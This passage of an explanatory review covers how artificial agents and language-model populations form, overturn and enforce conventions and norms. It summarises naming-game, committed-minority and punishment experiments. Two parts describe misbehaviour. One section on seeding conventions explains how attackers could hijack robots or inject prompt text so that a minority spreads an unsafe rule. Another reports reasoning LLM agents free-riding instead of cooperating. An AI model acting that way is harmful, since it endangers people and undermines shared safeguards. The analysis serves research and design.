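Recordings can't test for standoffs either. A recorded driver never waits to see what the other car will do, so two cars can't end up waiting for each other as robotaxis have on real streets. To test for standoffs, researchers would have to pair programs trained separately by different companies, and neither set of results includes such a trial. If each company used human recordings from the same region, their cars might well have compatible habits, because human driving would act as a focal point. The cars would then be adopting an existing convention.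 Designers should probably want that on public roads, but it doesn't help where people have no convention to copy.

### Agents that propose a rule

In *NEMAS* (Anavankot, Cranefield and Savarimuthu, 2024), agents work out a rule and propose it to each other instead of learning one from repeated failures. The idea comes from *norm entrepreneurs*, people who try to change what their society expects. Any agent can take this role, and no central program sets the rules.

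The agents cross a park, represented as a grid of paths, lawns and open spaces. Each plans its own best route and ignores the others until one comes close and seems to be heading for the same stretch of path. The agent that notices this marks out the area where the two might get in each other's way and estimates where the other agent plans to leave it. Anavankot and colleagues don't specify how it makes this estimate. The agent then searches for sequences of moves that would get both agents through.

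It compares these plans by their *regret*, which is how much worse a plan is for an agent than the agent's own best route. If an agent's best route takes 6 steps and the plan makes it take 8, its regret is 2 steps. The search discards a plan only if another plan has lower regret for every agent and lower total regret.

If one plan has equal regret for both agents and the lowest total, the entrepreneur proposes only that plan. Otherwise it offers two sets of plans, one better for itself and one better for its partner. Each agent picks its favourite from its own set, and a joint coin toss decides between the two picks. Neither agent has to trust the other to toss fairly. In one common method, each commits to a hidden 0 or 1, both reveal their numbers, and the result depends on whether they match. If the partner rejects the proposal, both return to their own routes and may block each other.

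Anavankot and colleagues tested the planning on four layouts with two agents. In one, the agents face each other across a lawn, and each has two equally short ways round. The plan sends them round different sides, so neither has to go farther. In another, both agents have the same zigzag path as their only shortest route, so one has to make a detour. A third layout produced 100 plans, 50 better for one agent and 50 better for the other, but these reduced to two.

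To make a plan reusable, the entrepreneur rewrites it as a list of stages for each agent. At each stage, an agent is free to take its best route, must choose among its best moves, or must accept a worse one. Each restriction is an obligation or a prohibition, such as staying put for one step. Removing the exact times and places leaves a pattern that may fit other layouts. For example, the zigzag path and the layout with 100 plans share a pattern, with the two agents' roles swapped.

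An accepted plan becomes a candidate norm. Both agents can propose it again when they meet others in a similar situation, and Anavankot and colleagues count it as an established norm once a high proportion of agents accept it. They describe this last stage but didn't simulate a proposal spreading through a population, and they leave to future work how an agent would recognise that an old pattern fits a new situation. The work shows how two agents could find and describe a solution, but not that it would be generally adopted.

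Anavankot and colleagues also leave open what happens when an agent accepts a plan and then breaks it. An agent that lost the coin toss may be tempted to hurry into the narrow stretch first. They suggest tracking agents' reputations and using auditors to check that entrepreneurs don't offer only plans that suit themselves.

### How much of the rule is new

Agents that propose plans to each other can coordinate the first time they meet, instead of learning from crashes by trial and error. A plan can also include several moves. For example, one car could pull in beside a parked van, wait for two steps and then carry on, whereas a rule such as "yield to the left" fixes only one choice. But the agents need a common message format, similar maps and some idea of how much a plan would inconvenience the others, none of which Shoham and Tennenholtz's drivers needed.

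If each agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, two agents have 25 joint moves at each step and about 244 million possible sequences over six steps. The agents arrange these moves into a sequence that no designer wrote down, but the designers supplied the moves themselves, the way to calculate regret, the three kinds of stage, and the procedure for making and accepting an offer. They also decided what counts as a good compromise by having the entrepreneur prefer equal regret.

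Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined a new kind of part arriving at a factory where robots have worked for five years. The robots can assemble it with either of two attachments, both invented after the robots were designed. Parts made with different attachments don't fit together without an expensive conversion. The highest cumulative reward rule would still work, because it relies only on the rewards each option has brought and never mentions particular actions. The designer therefore didn't have to foresee the options, though somebody still had to invent the attachments and tell the robots that they could use them.

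Neither approach would lead the two delivery robots to swap loads across a blocked corridor. A learning robot would try this only if "hand over the load" was among its actions. An entrepreneur could find it by searching, but only if its model included that action and the fact that another company's robot could finish the delivery. Designers could add both in advance, but giving each robot eight actions instead of five raises the number of joint sequences over six steps from 244 million to almost 69 billion.

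## Language-model populations that form and overturn conventions

The simulated drivers learned by adding up the rewards from each action. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can adapt to partners without further training because its answer depends on its prompt, which can include a record of earlier meetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether groups of these models would settle on a shared word, as the Kilobots did.

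### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Each population consisted of copies of one model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama (Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct). Populations usually had 24 agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

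The prompt explained these rules and told each agent to maximise its own points, given how its partner behaved. It also listed the agent's last five meetings, with both agents' letters, the result and the points. It didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population, and nothing in it rewarded agreement across the group. The researchers shuffled the ten letters for every agent at every meeting, so agents couldn't agree just by picking the first one. They also quizzed the models to check that they could follow the rules.

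In the Kilobots' naming game, the designers wrote the rule for updating a robot's list of words. The result here is more interesting because the model determined how to use its record of meetings. But the agents only picked from a list they were given, whereas the Kilobots generated their own words.

With all four models, the agents agreed on a letter. Three models did so by the fifteenth "population round", a unit of time that grows with the number of agents, and Llama-2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. The larger populations needed about as many meetings per agent as the smaller ones, whereas in the original naming game, going from 24 agents to 200 would nearly triple that number. The difference is probably due to the fixed list of letters, since these agents never have to discard a hundred invented words.

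### How unbiased agents can form a biased group

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although all would have worked equally well. With the whole alphabet available, populations always settled on "A", because nearly every agent picked it from the start. When the list had ten letters and no "A", populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2 agents still favoured some letters, even though individual agents with empty memories showed no significant preference among them.

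To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 tests with an empty memory, Llama-3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with no preference. After one meeting, its choices were still balanced overall, but agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

The bias appeared at the third meeting. Each row below compares a history of two meetings with its mirror image, in which Q and M swap places.

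| First two meetings | Then chooses M | With Q and M swapped, then chooses Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Q and clashed, then chose M and clashed | 55% | 15% |
| Chose Q and clashed, then chose M and matched | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then chose Q and clashed | 94% | 84% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the higher percentage in every row, whereas the two percentages would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Nearly four fifths of the total difference comes from agents that clashed twice. On average over these eight histories, an agent chooses M 56% of the time.

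This small lead grows quickly. When two such agents meet, both choose M in about 32% of cases (0.56 squared) and both choose Q in about 19%. Agents nearly always keep a letter that has just matched, so far more of them settle on M than on Q, and later agents are more likely to meet M users. Ashery and colleagues call M the "strong" convention and Q the "weak" one.

They conclude that developers must test groups of agents as well as single ones. This is good advice, although each agent already responded to certain histories with the bias. A developer could have found it by giving a single agent made-up histories and swapping the letters. But with ten letters and a memory of five meetings, there are 10 billion possible histories, so running the group is a practical way to find the ones that matter.

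### How a committed minority wins

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter and introduced a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other letter. The *tipping point* is the smallest share of committed agents needed to make everyone else switch. Ashery and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with people in which it was about 25%.

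A simplified model shows how this can happen. Ordinary agents remember their last five partners' letters and use whichever letter is more common. They meet at random in a large population, and 25% of the agents are committed to a new letter. The chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners were committed is about 10%, so a tenth of the ordinary agents switch. The new letter then turns up in 33% of meetings instead of 25%, so more agents switch. Repeating the calculation gives shares of 40%, 49%, 61%, 77% and 94%, and soon everyone uses the new letter. If only 10% are committed, the new letter's share rises to 11% and stops there.

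The tipping point in this model is about 17%, but it depends heavily on how readily agents switch:

| An agent switches once the new letter appears in | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 2 of its last 5 meetings | about 3% |
| 3 of its last 5 meetings | about 17% |
| 4 of its last 5 meetings | about 40% |
| all of its last 5 meetings | about 80% |

The language models varied about as much. The smallest committed group that overturned a convention was one agent out of 48 (2%) in a Llama-3 population, and the largest was 67% of a Llama-2 population. Strong conventions took more committed agents to overturn than weak ones. Llama-3.1 agents abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents, because they sometimes tried the other letter and then stuck with it. When the committed group was too small to overturn the convention, the population stayed mixed, with the committed agents still using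 their own letter.

These figures aren't fully comparable. The Llama-3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five. For the other models, the researchers counted only conventions overturned within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. Still, it seems clear that no single tipping point applies to all language models.

### The same game with twelve other models

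In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The game also used 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Ten of the models usually or always formed a convention, while Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B never did.

Small changes to the prompt could reverse these results. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when the same description was in a table. Llama-3.1-8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one when the prompt described the agent as self-interested.

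Bin Tareaf also introduced committed minorities of 10% to 40%. The smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. For two other models, even 40% wasn't enough. He tested only certain shares, so the true tipping points may be somewhat lower, but they again differ widely between models.

Bin Tareaf describes one run in detail. All 24 agents, copies of Qwen3-32B, shared a convention until six committed agents began using another name. After 162 interactions, the new name had taken over completely. By then, the average agent had taken part in 13 or 14 interactions, including three or four with a committed agent. He chose this run because the takeover succeeded, so it doesn't show how often six agents would be enough.

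Some of Bin Tareaf's populations agreed suspiciously fast. With five models, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 interactions. All the agents saw the names in the same order, and the program counted any unreadable reply as the first name. When he gave each agent its own order, these models still agreed, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the fewest his test could detect. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three *seeds* (runs that start from different random numbers) and took at least 14 times as long as before. Three runs are too few to say how often it would fail. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their letters from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their results.

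### Memory and local cliques

In both of these studies, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. They used eight different networks and let the agents, copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, remember 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Four of the networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths or tight local groups. (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these "centralized", although no agent was in charge.)

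Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings. The table shows how often neighbours matched at the end, and how many meetings passed before the number of letters in use stabilised.

| Network | Memory | Final matches | Meetings before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 meetings | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths | 10 meetings | 85.2% | 615 |
| Long paths or tight groups | 2 meetings | 94.2% | 926 |
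| Long paths or tight groups | 10 meetings | 89.1% | 190 |

In the networks with long paths or tight groups, agents settled fastest when they had long memories, but into cliques that used different letters. Longer memories left more letters in use in both kinds of network. This is consistent with the result for the simulated drivers, which agreed more often when they forgot old experience.

An agent between two cliques could get stuck. Suppose two of its neighbours use M and one uses Q. Always choosing M earns it an average of 50 points per meeting, while always choosing Q would earn 0, so it has no reason to change, and neither do its neighbours if they are in a similar position. A short memory makes the agent less certain. The chance that it remembers Q at least as often as M is 56% with a memory of two meetings, but 21% with a memory of ten. The occasional wrong guess lets the border between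 cliques move until one clique disappears.

Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched less often than others in the same network. A robot that works in two wards could have the same trouble.

Memory can't be too short, though. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), groups of ten agents chose from ten made-up labels such as "sol" and "vel". When the prompt contained no record of partners' labels, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. With a record of the last three or ten meetings, every run reached full agreement at least briefly.

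Saab and Abdallah also varied who met whom. In some runs, a program paired agents whose preferences among the labels were already similar. The program controlled who met but didn't choose a label. Populations of Qwen2.5-32B never agreed in 126 of these runs, even though every agent took part in every round. They agreed in all 18 runs when partners were random, and in all 18 under each of the methods that brought different groups together. Robots could end up in a similar position without such a program, since those that work on the same ward meet one another most.

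Some populations reached agreement and then lost it. When agents had a memory of past meetings, populations of Qwen2.5-14B reached full agreement in all 72 runs and later lost it in all of them, and only 31 of those runs ended in agreement. Populations of the larger Qwen2.5-32B lost agreement in 3 of 72 runs and regained it each time. The smaller model was also more easily swayed by a single recent meeting. After four meetings with partners that used one label and a fifth with a partner that used another, it favoured the latest label 69% of the time, against 3% for the larger model. This difference can't fully explain the lost agreements, because populations recovered when Saab and Abdallah inserted a conflicting record.

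### Populations that mix models

Robots from different makers would probably use different models. Saab and Abdallah found that a mix of models can fail to agree even if each model coordinates well with its own copies. Groups of Yi-1.5-6B alone nearly always reached agreement. But a group that combined Yi with TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5 repeatedly ended with eight agents on one label and two on another, divided by model family. Yi agents saw a different label from another model in about a thousand meetings, but adopted it in at most 3% of them.

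More contact would therefore not have solved the problem. A similar mixture of Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama, without Yi, reached lasting agreement under most arrangements. These results come from only three seeds per arrangement, but they suggest that a hospital should test the exact combination of models it plans to use, not just each maker's robots separately.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

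Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that these results can't be distinguished from data leakage. The naming game is a well-known experiment, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of it and be reproducing the published outcome. A related concern is that copies of one model share preferences, so they could agree without influencing one another.

Ashery and colleagues wrote *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) in response to Barrie and Törnberg, who had called it trivial that a model keeps picking a word that has worked. The reply defends the rule for updating words as a standard part of the game and points to two results that this criticism leaves out. Populations favoured certain letters even when individual agents initially did not, and small committed minorities overturned conventions, as theory and experiments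 with people had predicted.

The second result is less convincing than the first, because a model that had memorised the human experiments would also reproduce their findings. The differences from those experiments are better evidence. A model repeating the known result should tip at around 25%, but the actual figures ranged from 2% to 67%. The published experiments also don't explain why an agent that has clashed twice should prefer M to Q.

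Shared preferences certainly influence which conventions form in some experiments, and they explain why whole populations settled on "A". Bin Tareaf's models usually agreed on the same name even after he shuffled the list separately for each agent, so he attributes their conventions to a shared preference for certain names, with some negotiation when the list order gives no cue.

But shared preferences can't explain all of the agreement, so the agents in these experiments must have influenced one another. Before their main experiment, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked Gemini for a letter 2,000 times, giving it no memory, and it chose each letter about equally often. Saab and Abdallah used labels that had no established meaning. Their agents never agreed when they couldn't see their partners' choices, and mixing up the records between agents made agreement less common.

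Bin Tareaf also found signs of memorised behaviour in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. He changed the rules so that rejecting always earned the responder 40 points. Qwen3-32B then rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it more. Its cutoff was close to the one usually reported for people. Only one of the 12 models put its cutoff where the new rules required.

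He also tried a naming game that rewarded agents for choosing different names, and writes that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form. If the agents really kept agreeing when agreeing lost them points, the result supports the critics, because agents responding to their rewards would have stopped.

Most plausibly, the agents often choose a particular letter through interaction, while their habit of copying a partner after a clash may come from training. If it does, the convention is no less useful, but the habit would be less dependable in situations unlike anything in the training data, which is where robots would most need it.

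### Robots that plan with language models

Some robots already use language models to plan. SayCan, a 2022 system, uses one to choose among a robot's available skills. If two delivery robots recorded their meetings and added the records to their models' prompts, they could plausibly settle an arbitrary choice, such as which robot goes first. They would need to remember past partners' choices, meet robots outside their usual group, and run models that respond to one another.

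The corridor is harder than the letter game partly because a robot can't always tell what its partner has chosen. A partner that has stopped, for example, may not be giving way. Agents in the letter game always learned exactly what their partners had chosen, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents' choices depended more on their partners' past letters than on their own past rewards. The letter game also rewarded both agents equally for making the same choice, unlike the passing game.

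The agents had no bodies and faced no deadlines. Two robots 4 metres apart, each moving towards the other at 1 metre per second, will meet in two seconds, so a model that takes three seconds to answer is useless unless the robots stop first. Trial and error would also fail often at first, since two agents choosing among ten equally attractive letters pick different ones in nine out of ten first meetings.

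Robots could avoid these problems by exchanging proposed rules over radio while they charge, and letting a simpler program apply the agreed rule in the corridor. They would still need to mean the same thing by the words in the rule. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) studied how two language-model agents can invent a code for eight objects. One agent saw four of the objects and sent a short string of symbols to indicate one, and the other had to pick it out. In the best setup, where each agent had a private notebook and 25 possible messages, the agents chose correctly 87% of the time after 150 rounds of practice. However, they saw identical descriptions of the objects and learned the right answer after every round. Two robots looking at a gap between beds from opposite ends would have neither advantage.

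Agents can also agree on something false. Saab and Abdallah had groups of six agents answer 100 exam questions on which the model was especially uncertain. With random partners, all six agreed on a wrong answer in 28% of runs and on the right one in 14%. It could therefore be dangerous for robots to decide by agreement whether a corridor is clear, though they can safely choose its name that way.

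The experiments don't show whether language models would invent a new action, because the agents chose from options the researchers supplied. The researchers also used fairly old or small models. Newer ones may do better, but Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 behaved so differently from one another that a newer version may not keep an older one's conventions.

### Who gets to seed a convention

Designers can use a committed minority to introduce a good convention among robots they don't control. Suppose a hospital has 40 delivery robots, and one company made eight of them. If those eight always follow a safe rule and the others switch after seeing it in three of five meetings, the simplified model predicts that the rule will spread to all 40, because eight robots are 20% of the group and the tipping point is 17%. The company could then let its robots adapt like the others, since the convention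 would sustain itself.

An outsider who took over the same company's update server would control the same eight robots. The outsider could use them to spread a rule that blocks a fire door or always favours one company's deliveries, and the rule could remain after the company had repaired its own robots. Ashery and colleagues warn of this danger and mention that attackers could create it by inserting text into agents' prompts. The other robots would have trouble detecting the attack, because a committed robot looks just like an ordinary one that has had different experiences.

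Making some robots keep the good convention permanently does little to protect it. In the simplified model, if 10% of the robots never abandon it, the attacker's tipping point rises only from about 17% to 18%. Even 20% raises it only to 21%, because the remaining robots can still switch. If the attack succeeded, the robots that never switch would also keep clashing with the others.

Designers could do more by making agents slower to switch. Requiring four contrary meetings out of five, instead of three, raises the model's tipping point to 40%, but it makes good conventions equally hard to introduce. Designers could also test which conventions are strong for the models in use. A strong, safe convention is easy to establish and hard to dislodge. If the unsafe convention is the strong one, as few as one robot in 48 might be enough to introduce it, or it might spread without any robot promoting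 it, so designers should build the safe rule into the robots' software instead of leaving it to be learned.

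## Agents that learn which behaviour to punish

A convention can outlast the committed minority that introduced it, but a norm that requires robots to give something up lasts only if someone punishes those that break it. Researchers have tested whether agents can learn to punish one another in this way.

### An overused charging station

Suppose the meal robot and the linen robot share a charging station. Charging slows as a battery fills, so the two do best if each unplugs at 80%. A robot that stays until 100% gains 2, because it can work longer before its next charge, but the other robot loses 3 by waiting.

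| | Linen robot unplugs at 80% | Linen robot stays to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| **Meal robot unplugs at 80%** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Meal robot stays to 100%** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Staying earns a robot 2 more whatever the other does. If both stay, however, each gets 2 instead of 3.

*A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes enforcement as a way to offset what agents gain by breaking a norm. At the station, one robot could refuse to let the other have its next turn. A robot that overstays then loses *s* with probability *q*, so it does better to unplug when *qs* is greater than 2. The sanction must be above 2 if the other robot always notices, above 4 if it notices half the time, and above 10 if it notices one time in five.

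Mistaken sanctions make enforcement harder. If robots also have a probability *e* of sanctioning a partner that unplugged on time, perhaps because they misread its battery level, the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*s* > 2. With *q* at 50% and *e* at 10%, the sanction has to exceed 5 instead of 4, and robots that always comply lose about 0.5 per charge to mistaken sanctions.

### Who pays for the sanction

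A robot that sanctions another usually loses something too. Suppose it loses 1 point because it has to stop and block the socket. With only two robots, this may be worthwhile, since preventing a single overstay saves the punisher 3 points. But if ten robots share the station and the loss of 3 is spread over the other nine, preventing an overstay saves each of them only a third of a point. The punisher then gains overall only if its sanction prevents more than three overstays, and each robot would do better to let another one do the sanctioning.

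*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language-model agents, calls this a second-order dilemma. Robots could sanction those that fail to sanction, but that also burdens whichever robots do it. Designers could also let the punisher take the offender's next turn, or build in a motive to punish. Both experiments below reward agents for punishing, so they mainly test what agents can learn once the designers have dealt with this problem.

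### Learning to punish before learning to comply

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed eight agents at a time in a small two-dimensional world where they ate berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, but only took effect 100 steps later, when further berries began to earn the agent 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it.

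Agents could also fire a beam at one another. This cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The agents began by acting at random and received only coloured pixels as input, so they had to learn even how to aim. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | Forbidden berries | Populations trained |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | 15 |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | 15 |

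An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour, but only the other agents could see this mark. Hitting a marked agent earned the shooter a net 15 points and removed the mark. The target still lost 35, so the group lost 20 points overall with each hit. By the same reasoning as at the charging station, and ignoring the poison, a forbidden berry worth 4 points isn't worth eating if the chance of being hit is above 4/35, or about 11%.

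The agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without rules. Groups with either set eventually earned more than groups without rules, even with the losses from punishment included. The groups with the silly rule earned the most in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the sixth was no longer significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

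The order in which the agents learned helps to explain this. They first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then got better at shooting marked ones, and then began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule it has broken, but agents must learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. The silly rule led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Punishment then became quicker and more reliable, so agents could more easily learn which berries to avoid, including the poisonous ones.

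The researchers tested this explanation by putting agents from different points in training alone in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to shoot the marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

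The experimenters chose the forbidden berries, had the program mark every offender, and rewarded agents for punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore haven't shown that punishment would arise by itself. The result is also a weak argument for giving robots pointless rules. If the agents lacked practice, designers could let robots practise enforcement in simulation before deployment, so that made-up violations don't delay anyone.

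### Learning what the group disapproves of

Robots from different makers would have no experimenter to mark offenders. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned what the group disapproved of from a public record, which listed every occasion when one agent could have punished another, what the first agent observed, and whether it punished. Rival companies could share such a record without revealing their robots' programs or rewards. The researchers suggest that cars could log who honks at whom and learn from the log how driving customs differ between cities. Human drivers could add to the log by honking.

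Each agent used the record to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories. The classifier estimated whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent was observing. The agent received a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty, normally twice as large, for punishing any other behaviour.

A small chance difference in who gets punished can turn into a rule, because the training gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. Suppose that, early on, grey agents make up 30% of those punished and 25% of those spared. The classifier then estimates the chance that the group disapproves of a grey agent as 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%, which is above its threshold of 50%. Every agent now gets a bonus for punishing grey agents, so grey agents' share of the punishments grows. Vinitsky and colleagues call this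 a "bandwagon" effect.

The agents played two games. In one, they planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting only one. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. Planting took time, so each agent did better if others did it. Agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted and could turn grey after eating, which made it easy to spot those that weren't planting. In the other game, agents had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each again did better if others did the work.

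In both games, groups with the classifier earned more on average than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting what agents lost when they were punished. They were also better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the first game and rose in the second, so the improvement must have come from better-aimed punishment. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves still did better than the ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the full public record.

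However, the researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise the groups' earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has ended a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier stops predicting that the group will disapprove of it. Stopping the learning prevents this, but robots with such classifiers couldn't learn that a hospital had changed its charging rule.

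A physical robot that overstays doesn't turn grey, so the station would have to display how long each robot had been plugged in. A company could also save its robots time by leaving out the motive to punish, which would make the second-order dilemma a problem among companies. It could also fill the record with complaints about a rival's robots. In the grey-agent example, a difference of five percentage points was enough to create a rule.

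### Gentler messages

A punishment on its own doesn't explain what the offender did wrong. *Punish and Voice*, an earlier study of people and simulated agents, reports that punishment increases cooperation more when it comes with a message about the norm.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, looked at subtler messages in a simulated pandemic. Their 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. A norm prohibited visibly ill agents from entering the three public places. The researchers compared five societies. In "Primitive", nobody reacted to violations. In "Penalty", healthy agents could force offenders into quarantine. The other three replaced almost half of these sanctions with something milder:

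- In "Emote", others showed their feelings, and offenders also felt guilt.
- In "Tell", others warned the offender that it could end up in quarantine. The offender treated this as half a sanction.
- In "Hint", others were cold towards the offender, which inferred that a sanction might follow and gave this 30% of a sanction's weight. Offenders felt guilt here too.

| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stayed home |
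|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
| Penalty | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Emote | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Tell | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Hint | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

Tzeng and colleagues measured effect sizes with Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of one group, and counted 0.8 or more as large. Compared with Penalty, Hint had an effect size of 3.2 for the share of healthy agents, 5.7 for deaths and 16.2 for vaccination, but only 0.29 for staying home. The largest figures partly reflect how little the results varied between runs. The paper is inconsistent about some comparisons with Emote. For example, they describe the difference in how well agents met their goals as small, but their table gives an effect size of 3.67.

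Hints thus made little difference to the behaviour the norm governed. The lower death rate is probably due more to vaccination, which no rule required, and it's unclear why agents in Penalty, Emote and Tell avoided it. Healthy agents that went to get vaccinated risked quarantine, because the norm kept ill agents out of the clinic and healthy agents looked ill to others a fifth of the time. Agents in Hint also ran this risk, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself.

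The experiment doesn't show that gentleness in itself works better, because Emote and Tell were gentler than Penalty but did slightly worse on most measures. Hint was the only society whose agents combined guilt with anticipation of future sanctions, which may explain its advantage. The researchers also set the weight of every message and assumed that all messages were honest. Losing a turn at the charger delays any robot, but a robot would respond to a warning only if its designer had programmed it to avoid warnings.

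### Language models that can punish

Recent experiments with language models have been less encouraging. They often use the *public goods game*, in which players put tokens into a common pot that benefits everyone, so each gains by contributing less than the others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a version where players could pay to punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. With punishment available, people contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round, while the agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. Larger models didn't reverse the result. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out in the next, so the agents don't seem to have been retaliating.

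In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. The paper reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, become free-riders in such games. This matches the charging station calculation, in which a robot that considers only its own payoff overstays and leaves the punishing to others.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because the agents in the two berry worlds were rewarded for punishing and had a very long time to learn. But these results suggest that robots that plan with language models will need more than a way to sanction one another to uphold a norm.

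Other recent work looks at how agents should enforce norms. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) reports lower sanctioning costs when enforcement is adapted to the situation. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies how people learn *metanorms*, informal rules about how to enforce other rules, by watching others punish. Metanorms vary considerably between human societies, and robots from different makers could easily have different ones. If one company's robots punish a robot for overstaying by refusing it one turn, and another company's refuse it ten, the first company's robots may treat the second's as offenders.

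### Enforcement works for bad rules too

A sanction works if the expected sanction is greater than what a robot loses by complying, whether or not the rule benefits others. If robots at the station notice half of all violations and impose a sanction of 5, they can uphold any rule that a robot loses less than 2.5 by following, such as "unplug at 80%", "turn in a full circle before plugging in" or "linen robots may not use the fast socket". If they also sanction robots that let offenders off, even a robot whose designer considers the rule unfair loses by not enforcing it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

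In experiments, Köster's agents learned to avoid a harmless forbidden berry as well as the poisonous one. Some of Vinitsky's groups settled on planting blue berries, although every agent would have been better off with either red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that pointless rules can be useful. They call a rule *silly* if following it has no direct material effect on anyone else. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers on their arrows and make far more arrows than they need. On nine trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

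Agents can use silly rules to learn whether a group enforces its rules at all. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, two randomly chosen agents, a potential victim and a bystander, meet a potential rule-breaker, who complies only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the rule-breaker complies and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Agents don't know what share of the group are punishers, and they can leave the group at any time. If 60% are punishers, the potential victim gains 0.2 on average when the rule is important. If only 40% are, it loses 0.2.

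An agent with little experience can easily misjudge how many others are punishers. If it weakly believes that 60% are, meeting a single non-punisher lowers its estimate to 40%, while an agent with the same initial estimate but a long record lowers it only to 59%. Silly rules let agents gather more observations without risking a loss as a victim. In simulations where 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of groups survived a sudden loss of confidence, keeping half of their 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

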